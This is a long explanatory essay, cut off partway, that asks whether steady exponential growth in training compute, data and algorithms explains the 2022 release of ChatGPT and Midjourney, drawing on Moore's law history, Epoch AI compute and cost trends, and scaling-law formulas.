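# Does a Moore's-law-like trend in compute and algorithms explain the sudden arrival of ChatGPT and Midjourney?

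## The text and image models of 2022 and what a trend would have to explain

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in conversation. OpenAI opened it to the public on 30 November 2022. Midjourney, made by a company of the same name, generates pictures from typed descriptions and opened to the public in July 2022. Researchers had built programs of both kinds before, but most people had never used one. According to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022), ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and 100 million in two months.

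One explanation for the sudden arrival of ChatGPT and Midjourney is that computing power, training data and training methods had improved at steady exponential rates for years, much as the number of transistors on a chip had, and reached a useful level in 2022. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, described AI progress as "predictably driven" by compute (the computing power that goes into a system), data and algorithms, and contrasted this with the common belief that technology advances through flashes of insight that nobody can foresee. Judging the explanation requires some machine learning vocabulary, a clear understanding of Moore's law and an exact account of what happened in 2022.

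### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that represent an input, such as a sentence or a picture, multiplies them by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. The multipliers and some added constants are the network's parameters, which start out random. A training program runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and adjusts each one a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with more examples. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model and a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion parameters.

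A language model is trained to predict the next token of a text. OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the announcement of the company's first image generator, defines a token as any symbol from a fixed vocabulary, just as each English letter is a token from an alphabet of 26. In practice, most text tokens are short words or pieces of words. DALL·E had a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens for captions and another of 8,192 for pictures. It treated each picture as a string of 1,024 tokens, so it could produce an image one token at a time, as a language model produces a sentence.

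The loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, the error at that point is −ln *p*, and the loss is the average of these errors. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. If it always gave that token a probability of one half, the loss would be 0.69, and at one tenth it would be 2.30. A loss of 2.30 is therefore equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Researchers call that ten the perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A lower loss does not by definition make a model more truthful or helpful, because the formula measures neither.

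A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token, two to run the token through the network and four to work out the corrections. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on at least 300 billion tokens, according to the magazine Asterisk. By that rule, its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The Perceptron Mark I of 1957, the first artificial neural network, took around 700,000 operations to train, according to Henshall.

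Asterisk also breaks training compute into four factors: the length of the training run, the number of processors, the peak speed of each, and the share of the time they spend calculating. Only peak speed depends on progress in making chips. A company can also increase the total by buying more processors or training for longer, neither of which depends on Moore's law.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of data. After pre-training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions or converse. OpenAI (2022) wrote that, for ChatGPT, people wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's replies, and the company used both in training.

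### Moore's law

The engineer Gordon Moore ran research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the observation now called Moore's law. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, explained that packing more components onto one chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them. Past a certain point, though, flaws spoil so many chips that each working component costs more again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore noted that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970. He saw no reason the rate would not hold for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975. The evidence was thin, since Moore had drawn the line through five points from the years 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

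Ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, found that the annual doubling had held, and tried to account for it. On that trend complexity had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959, which is sixteen doublings in sixteen years. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. Together they make 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 for what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought that cleverness had almost run its course, with perhaps another factor of four to come, and so expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Transistors per chip doubling about every two years is what most people now mean by Moore's law. (Newspapers often put it at eighteen months, a figure whose origin nobody could tell the business scholar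 Ethan Mollick.)

Moore's law has been less regular than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) argued that it is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore's 1975 forecast relied on a new kind of memory chip that failed because natural background radiation disturbed it. Growth therefore slowed immediately instead of by 1980, and component counts fell short of the forecast, although the two-year doubling time turned out to be right. Mollick also fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling every 26 months, with the curve accounting for 76 percent of the variation. The trend in cost, Moore's original measure, has held up less well. Asterisk reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2011 while the number per chip kept rising.

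Moore's law is an observed regularity, not a law of physics, and the industry came to use it as a target. Moore agreed that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted in the trade publication Bits&Chips. Mollick explains how competition enforced the pace. When Japanese firms brought out the 64K generation of memory chips almost two years ahead of most American firms, the latecomers faced higher costs and falling prices, and lost the market. The American industry began to write the expected pace into a common roadmap in 1992. Other countries joined in 1998 and the roadmap ran until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan.

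A trend in AI is comparable to Moore's law if it has the features that made Moore's law useful. It must double at a constant rate, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It must keep that rate through many doublings, since almost anything that grows looks exponential for a while. People must also be able to use it to make predictions, as Moore did in 1965 when he forecast a number for a specific year. The trend need not be a law of nature. One that depends on companies' willingness to spend can meet these conditions for decades, though it can end if they stop spending.

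Even a very good trend of this kind can't date a product's arrival, because it only predicts when a quantity will reach a given level. In the same 1965 article, Moore foresaw home computers and "personal portable communications equipment" but gave no date for either. Mollick describes how, in the late 1960s, factories could already make more complex chips than designers knew how to use, so the chips on sale fell below the trend line, and Moore left those years off the graph. Writers on AI call such a stock of unused inputs an overhang. When there is an overhang, a product can appear suddenly even though no input has suddenly increased.

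### What happened between 2020 and 2022

| Date | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3, a text model from OpenAI | Subscribers, about a million within two years |
| 5 January 2021 | DALL·E, OpenAI's first image generator | OpenAI published sample pictures |
| 6 April 2022 | DALL·E 2 | 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users at first |
| Mid-July 2022 | Midjourney's open beta | Anyone, through the chat service Discord |
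| 20 July 2022 | DALL·E 2's beta | A million people from a waiting list, over several weeks |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI | Anyone, as a free download |
| 28 September 2022 | DALL·E 2 without a waiting list | Anyone |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Anyone, free of charge |

Accounts of Midjourney's opening differ by about two weeks. VICE's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E* describes a 24-hour trial that began on a Monday night in July and led to a fully open beta two days later. The Decoder's *Midjourney* says the service opened a week after DALL·E 2's beta, with a new version of the algorithm. The table gives the earlier date, when anyone could first sign up.

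The table combines three things that need separate explanations. The first is the level of ability. Image models made much better pictures in 2022 than in 2021. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* (2022) reports that evaluators comparing the two DALL·E systems, which are fifteen months apart, preferred the newer one for photorealism 88.8 percent of the time and for matching the caption 71.7 percent of the time. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own products, but the photorealism margin is large enough to leave little doubt that the pictures improved. ChatGPT could also hold a conversation in a way that GPT-3 could not when it was released.

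These abilities existed before the public could use them, so their release dates are a separate question. OpenAI stated that the model underlying ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, most of a year before the launch, though post-training took up some of that time. DALL·E 2 could already make its pictures in April. The Next Web reported at the time that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped for a summer launch but that the researchers wanted to study the risks first, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) attributed the slow rollout to safety concerns. Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, opened the service without knowing whether the servers would cope. Stability AI released its model for free, and its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* listed a memory requirement of 6.9 gigabytes, which a good home graphics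 card can supply. A trend in computing power would not have predicted when this handful of people would decide to release their models.

A trend would also have to explain why Midjourney's open beta and ChatGPT's release came only about four and a half months apart. Suppose that each kind of system becomes useful when some input crosses a threshold. An input that doubles every two years grows by only about 14 percent in that time, so the thresholds for text and images would have to be very close together. An input that doubles every six months grows by 70 percent, so the thresholds could be further apart. The timing is also less surprising if text and image models share methods, which they did in part. OpenAI described the first DALL·E as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Rivalry could also help explain the timing, at least among the image generators, three of which opened to a wide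 public within six weeks.

### The explanation as a chain

Stated in full, the claim that a Moore's-law-like trend produced ChatGPT and Midjourney has four links:

1. The inputs (training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency) grow at steady exponential rates.
2. More of these inputs lowers a model's loss by a predictable amount.
3. A lower loss brings abilities that people find useful.
4. Useful abilities reach the public as products.

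The links from compute to loss, ability and finally product can fail independently. Compute might have grown steadily because chips improved, or in bursts because companies decided to spend more, and bursts of spending would be a weaker basis for a forecast. Loss might fall smoothly while ability improves unevenly. Even Asterisk, which presents scaling sympathetically, concedes that it is hard to say what a given drop in loss means for how powerful a model is. Turning ability into a product took months for both DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT, in good part because of caution and design.

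The chain also fits language models better than image generators. Next-token loss is a natural measure for text, whereas the image systems that reached the public in 2022 used a different method, diffusion, and have no equally simple score. Midjourney is the hardest case because VICE found that the company had published nothing about its training data or methods, so outsiders cannot place it on a curve of compute or data. Evidence about image generators has to come mainly from DALL·E 2, Stable Diffusion and the research behind them.

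Each link therefore needs its own test. The growth of the inputs comes first because a forecast of the date would have had to start there.

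## Growth in training compute

Chip makers control only one of the four factors in training compute, the speed of the chips. Training compute can also be split into the money a developer spends and price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum buys. Either split can show how much of the growth came from better chips and how much from investment decisions that could have gone differently.

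### How fast training compute grew

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, gave early estimates of the training compute behind 15 well-known results whose papers included enough detail. Where Amodei and Hernandez knew the design of the network, they counted the operations for one example and multiplied by the number of examples processed in the whole run. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' actual speed, which they usually assumed was a third of peak. Both methods work for AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs. Counting operations over 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs gives about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of peak speed give about 5.0 × 10¹⁷. These results are close, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within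 a factor of two or three.

Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind that plays the board game Go, training compute rose 300,000-fold. On the line of best fit, compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly a tenfold rise each year. Doubling every two years would have produced a sevenfold rise over the same period. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the rate "astoundingly fast" and considered what would happen if it continued.

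Training compute did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, it would have grown more than 500-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 in May 2020. The researcher Alex Lyzhov found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues explained much of this discrepancy with a larger dataset in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They collected 123 systems from 1952 to 2022 that were highly cited, historically important, record-setting or in notable use, and fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to Moore's law, and about every 5.6 months afterwards. They also saw a separate group of very large models from late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo. These models used at least a hundred times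 as much compute as the trend among ordinary models, and their compute doubled about every 10 months.

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different years. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years Amodei and Hernandez had covered, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, almost the same as the OpenAI figure. The OpenAI series ended just after companies had started paying for a few exceptionally large runs, which made its trend steep. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat those runs as a separate trend, which also accounts for the apparent stall after 2017. They were not confident in this division, and had picked out the large models by eye before finding a statistical threshold that matched their choice.

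In 2024, the research group Epoch AI repeated its 2022 analysis with three times as many estimates. Training compute for notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, a doubling time of just under six months. Training compute for frontier models, those among the ten largest by compute when they came out, had grown 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch summarised all its results as growth of 4 to 5 times a year.

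| Source | Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known results | 2012–2017 | about 10× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2009 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 5.6 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
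| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest models at each date | 2018–2024 | 4.2× | 5.8 months |

The six-month figure has held up well, but its stability is clearer in hindsight. Using only data available before GPT-3, Epoch found that training compute had been growing 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch's estimate, some 67 times as much as GPT-3. Growth of 6.9-fold a year would have produced a run of that size by August 2022, while 3.2-fold would have taken until January 2024. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute was needed could only have narrowed the date to a window of about seventeen months.

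### From AlexNet to GPT-3

Training compute grew much faster than Moore's law between AlexNet in September 2012 and GPT-3 in late May 2020. AlexNet used 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³, an increase of roughly 640,000 times in 92 months, or one doubling every 4.8 months. Doubling every two years would have multiplied compute by only about 14 over the same period, so the actual increase was about 45,000 times larger.

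Moore's law counts transistors, so price-performance, the computing speed a dollar buys, is a fairer measure of what chip progress contributed. Epoch AI compiled data on 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. GPUs were designed to draw video game images, and they suit neural networks because they do many multiplications at once. Their price-performance doubled about every 2.5 years across all the chips and every 2.07 years for those typically used in machine learning. Over 92 months, it would grow 13-fold at the faster rate and 8-fold at the slower one. Using measured price-performance instead of Moore's law therefore doesn't change the conclusion.

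These rates may be too low because they measure arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, while newer chips gain extra speed by using shorter numbers, which are usually precise enough for neural networks. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.69 years for 32-bit numbers and every 1.44 years for 16-bit numbers. The paper also warns against "Huang's law", a much faster rate for Nvidia's chips, because it mixes different number lengths and chip makers cannot keep shortening numbers indefinitely. Even the 16-bit rate, ignoring the higher price of newer chips, gives only a factor of 40 over 92 months, so a factor of 16,000 would still have to come from elsewhere.

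Higher spending is the obvious candidate to explain this growth. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3. If price-performance rose 13-fold between AlexNet and GPT-3, spending must have risen about 49,000-fold, which implies that AlexNet cost about $95 to train. That is a believable price for using two gaming cards for less than a week.

### More chips, longer runs and larger budgets

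Epoch AI has divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into faster chips, larger clusters and longer training runs. Among the ten largest models at each date, chip speed grew about 1.4-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold and training time 1.5-fold. Counted in doublings, faster chips accounted for about 27 percent of the growth, larger clusters for about 41 percent and longer runs for about 33 percent. The share of peak speed that chips reached in practice also seems to have improved, by perhaps 10 percent a year, but only 22 models had usable figures. Starting the analysis in 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6-fold a year, so the division depends somewhat on the starting date.

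The financial evidence supports a similar conclusion. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training run for 45 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It counts the value that the chips, servers and networking equipment lost during the run, plus the cost of electricity. This cost had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.6-fold a year.

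Growth in training compute should equal growth in cost multiplied by improvement in price-performance. Cottier and colleagues assumed that price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year. With cost growth of 2.4-fold, that gives compute growth of 3.3-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch measured after 2018. Part of the gap may come from TPUs, the processors Google makes for itself, because Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their cost. Without TPUs, costs grew 2.9-fold a year, which gives compute growth of 4.0-fold. Shorter number formats, which the price-performance figure leaves out, could account for the rest. With either cost figure, growth in spending accounts for between 60 and 75 percent of the doublings in training compute.

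Cost estimates for single training runs are much less reliable than the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues put AlphaGo Zero at $600,000, while Sevilla and colleagues cite an outside estimate of $35 million for the same program. The 2024 estimates are accurate only within a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and within a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. By that method, GPT-4 cost about $40 million to train, including electricity but not staff. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. The larger figure better reflects the commitment involved, because someone had to buy the cluster before training could start, even if it was later used for other work.

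Chip progress is also uneven. Epoch AI measured the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, adjusted for number length. It rose about 49 percent a year on average, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. But it rose only about 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell generation. A developer could therefore gain little by waiting a few months for cheaper computing, unless a new generation was about to arrive.

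Amodei and Hernandez attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Before 2014 few researchers had the software to train on many GPUs, and most results used between one and eight. From 2014 to 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, but spreading the training examples over still more chips brought diminishing returns. New methods and faster connections between chips then raised the number that a run could use effectively. With a budget on GPT-3's scale, AlexNet's designers could have bought many more GPUs in 2012, but they could not have used them all effectively in one run. The growth came mostly from investment, if that includes the engineering that made large clusters useful.

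### Was the hardware already there?

Budgets could rise so quickly because the AI industry could use graphics processors (GPUs) that factories were already making for video games. AlexNet ran on two of Nvidia's GTX 580 gaming cards. Sevilla and colleagues trace the case for training large models on GPUs to a 2005 paper, and researchers trained image networks on GPUs in 2006. For several years, suitable chips were on sale but few people in machine learning used them.

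On the overhang account, developers could increase training compute much faster than chips were improving because their first runs were tiny compared with the hardware available. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez thought that the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Growth should slow once developers have used up the easily available hardware. Epoch tentatively offered this explanation for the slowdown it found around 2018, suggesting that beyond about 10²² FLOP, small GPU clusters no longer sufficed and developers needed large dedicated ones. The date of the slowdown is also uncertain, with an 80 percent interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

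Language models allow a separate test because they started small and grew quickly after the field had already built large systems for other purposes. The number of parameters in language models began doubling every four to eight months between 2016 and 2018, according to earlier work by Sevilla and others. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of February 2019, used about 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used 300 times as much fifteen months later. Over that time, growth of 4 to 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 6 to 7, and doubling every two years would have multiplied it by 1.5. Neither better chips nor the general trend in AI can account for the jump, which came from OpenAI's decision to put far more hardware into this kind of model.

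Training AlphaGo Zero took about two-thirds as much compute as training GPT-3 did almost three years later, so at least one company already had access to hardware on that scale. The compute used to train the largest language models grew rapidly until around mid-2020, when it caught up with that of the biggest systems of any kind and growth slowed to about 5 times a year. The overhang account predicts this pattern.

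Most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data, which separate machines can do with little communication. GPT-3, a single network with 175 billion parameters, has to be split across many chips that constantly exchange results, so the existence of enough chips in 2017 does not prove that anyone could have trained it. The date of the slowdown in language models is also uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from April 2019 to December 2021.

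The exceptional jump in language-model compute came between early 2019 and mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. By 2022 language models were already among the largest AI systems, and their compute was growing at about the same rate as that of other frontier systems. A sudden change in compute therefore cannot explain why fluent chatbots reached the public in November 2022, although the earlier jump may have been necessary for ChatGPT.

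### GPT-5 and the data centres of 2026

Growth in training compute depends on investment, so it can slow when developers find a better use for their money, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2025. Training compute had grown roughly 100-fold with each earlier GPT generation. At that pace, Transformer calculated, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI most likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the figures, and Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run.

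Epoch attributes the reversal to post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made additional post-training unusually effective. Epoch roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of improved post-training could match a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train. OpenAI chose a smaller model because applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments while competitors were gaining ground.

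GPT-5 was not an isolated case. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 5 times a year would have given a factor of more than 50. The largest runs stayed closer to the old trend. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, released by Elon Musk's company xAI in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,700 times the training compute of GPT-3, or growth of 4.3 times a year. The largest run no longer produced the best model, so the compute record became a poorer guide to ability.

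Data centre construction kept its pace when growth in training runs slowed. Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of large data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024, with the equivalent of about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the end of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus site held it, with about 760,000. The growth rate of 3.3 times a year is based on only ten record holders, and varying the estimates within their likely errors gives rates from 2.3 to 5.1. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power doubled every 10 months. Since computing capacity grew faster than power, part of the increase must have come from more efficient chips.

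The performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, through both more chips and better ones, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 systems. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives the same doubling time for the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter since 2024.

Larger sites do not necessarily mean larger training runs. A company may divide a site between several projects, run experiments on it or use it to answer customers' questions. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's annual spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even as the final run for its main model shrank. Developing GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5.

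The new capacity makes much larger runs possible. If the Prometheus site ran at a third of its peak speed, as Amodei and Hernandez assumed for GPUs in 2018, it could perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, or in just over three weeks if the training needed 16-bit instead of 8-bit numbers. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to scale post-training. Computing capacity was growing faster than the runs that used it, as Epoch pointed out, so developers were again building up an overhang, this time in their own data centres.

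## Training data and scaling laws

Larger clusters were useful only because developers also had more data to train on. Language models learn from text and image generators from captioned pictures, and by the late 2010s the web held enormous amounts of both. Training set size therefore depended mostly on how much of the web a developer chose to collect and could afford to process.

### How the training sets of language models grew

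Training sets grew about 1,400-fold between GPT-1, OpenAI's language model of June 2018, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model of March 2022. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, some of which are estimates because companies such as OpenAI stopped publishing theirs.

| Model | Developer | Date | Words or tokens in training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 1 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 11 billion |
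| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 370 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 4.9 trillion |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |

A token is about 0.8 of an English word, so counting in tokens rather than words hardly affects a comparison across years. Training may process more or fewer tokens than the training set contains. GPT-3's training processed about 300 billion.

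Epoch AI estimates that training sets for language models grow 3.7-fold a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) estimates 2.4-fold, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0, from a line fitted to about 80 large language models from 2010 to 2024. The lower rate fits the leading models better, since the table shows growth of about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Qwen3. In the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's training set grew 34-fold, far faster than either rate. Its training compute grew about 160-fold by Epoch AI's figures, or 300-fold with Transformer's lower estimate for GPT-2.

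### A stock of text that people had already written

OpenAI built WebText, the training set for GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to by December 2017, keeping only links with at least three "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. A second version added links from January to October 2018 and reached 23 billion tokens, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). DeepMind needed far more text for Chinchilla, and took about 45 percent of it from its own selection of web pages, 30 percent from books, 10 percent from a public web dataset called C4, 10 percent from news, 4 percent from computer code and 1 percent from Wikipedia. Training went through the selected web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times, so DeepMind was already reusing some of its preferred text by 2022.

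GPT-3's training set was roughly a thousandth the size of the searchable web, which Villalobos and colleagues estimated held 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They used Google's index of about 250 billion pages as a measure of the searchable web, and assumed an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and one token for every four bytes. Their estimate also allows for the uncertainty in each of these numbers.

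The stock of text on the web grew slowly. The size of Google's index barely changed over a decade, although between 2 and 16 percent of links stop working each year, so new pages must have replaced the lost ones. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the stock grew by between 0 and 10 percent a year. Training sets grew by 140 percent a year because developers were using an increasing share of the text that had accumulated over decades.

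Like the gaming cards that few machine learning researchers used before 2012, the web's text was available but unused, mainly because each extra token takes compute to process. Villalobos and colleagues likewise attribute the growth of training sets to the growth of computing power. Data therefore mostly followed compute, and was not an independent exponential trend that happened to mature alongside it in 2022. Any developer with the hardware could have collected the web earlier.

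### Pictures with captions

Image data has a similar history. Web pages often include short descriptions of their pictures, which give developers captions without paying anyone to write them. In January 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures that scores how well a caption fits a picture and later helped to steer image generators. In June 2021 Google trained a similar model, ALIGN, on 1.6 billion.

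OpenAI did not release its image-caption pairs, so outsiders assembled their own. LAION, a volunteer group, published an open set of the same size, LAION-400M, in 2021. *LAION-5B* (2022) described 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English captions, which the group had filtered with CLIP to remove pairs whose caption did not match the picture. The researchers used the pairs to replicate or fine-tune several models, including CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The largest open set had grown almost 15-fold in little more than a year, and nearly all the growth came from collecting pictures that were already online.

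The number of image-caption pairs is a weaker guide to an image model's quality than the number of tokens is to a language model's. Li, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, trained models on up to 600 million images and found that the quality and diversity of the dataset mattered more than its size. Denser and more varied captions, which dataset size doesn't measure, made the pictures match their descriptions better.

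### When public text runs out

A trend that relies on a limited supply of text must slow when that supply runs low. In 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Epoch's researchers forecast that developers would run out of high-quality text in 2026 (Fortune, 2024). They later pushed the date back. Villalobos and colleagues now expect the largest training sets to match the whole usable stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

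The date moved partly because developers learned to get more out of the same text. Careful filtering of web pages can produce better training data than hand-picked sources, and models can benefit from training on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10 to 40 percent of web text is usable after duplicates are removed, and that repetition can multiply the effective amount of text by up to five. Epoch AI puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 300 trillion in late 2027.

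Since then, new web pages have added less human writing than they used to. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 web pages collected in July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of them, and in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. But researchers have also become better at getting training value from a fixed stock of text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a formula for the value of repeated and paraphrased text on models of 14 and 30 million parameters, and the formula also held for models up to 20 times larger. Private messages and posts would add a great deal of text, but Villalobos and colleagues estimate that they would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and using them would seriously harm privacy.

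Language models were not close to any of these limits in 2022. Chinchilla's training set was less than half a percent of Epoch's estimate of the usable stock of text, so a shortage of data had not been holding language models back, and the supply did not suddenly grow that year.

### The two formulas

More data and a larger model both lower a language model's loss, and a scaling law describes by how much. Researchers fit one to the results of many smaller training runs and use it to predict a larger run. The most widely used form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla:

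L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited training, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters. A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- D is the number of tokens the model sees in training. B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- A, B, a and b are constants. Hoffmann and colleagues found A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, with E = 1.69.

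A formula for training compute links size and data:

C = 6ND

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a larger model must therefore train it on fewer tokens. GPT-3 and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute but divided it very differently between parameters and tokens.

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla |
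|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 175 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens seen in training, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 |
| Training compute, 6ND | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^a | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited training, B/D^b | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss, L | 2.00 | 1.94 |

Limited training text added four times as much to GPT-3's predicted loss as limited size did, so OpenAI would have done better with a smaller model and more text. Chinchilla is less than half as large as GPT-3 and has a lower predicted loss. The constants come from DeepMind's own text and tokens, so 2.00 is the predicted loss on DeepMind's data for a model with GPT-3's size and amount of training. The loss that OpenAI measured may differ.

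### Why the 2020 and 2022 experiments disagreed

OpenAI had published its own scaling law four months before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to a fixed power of each input, with exponents of −0.076 for parameters, −0.095 for data and −0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5 percent, as long as data was plentiful. Their formulas had no floor like E, although they noted that the curve must flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

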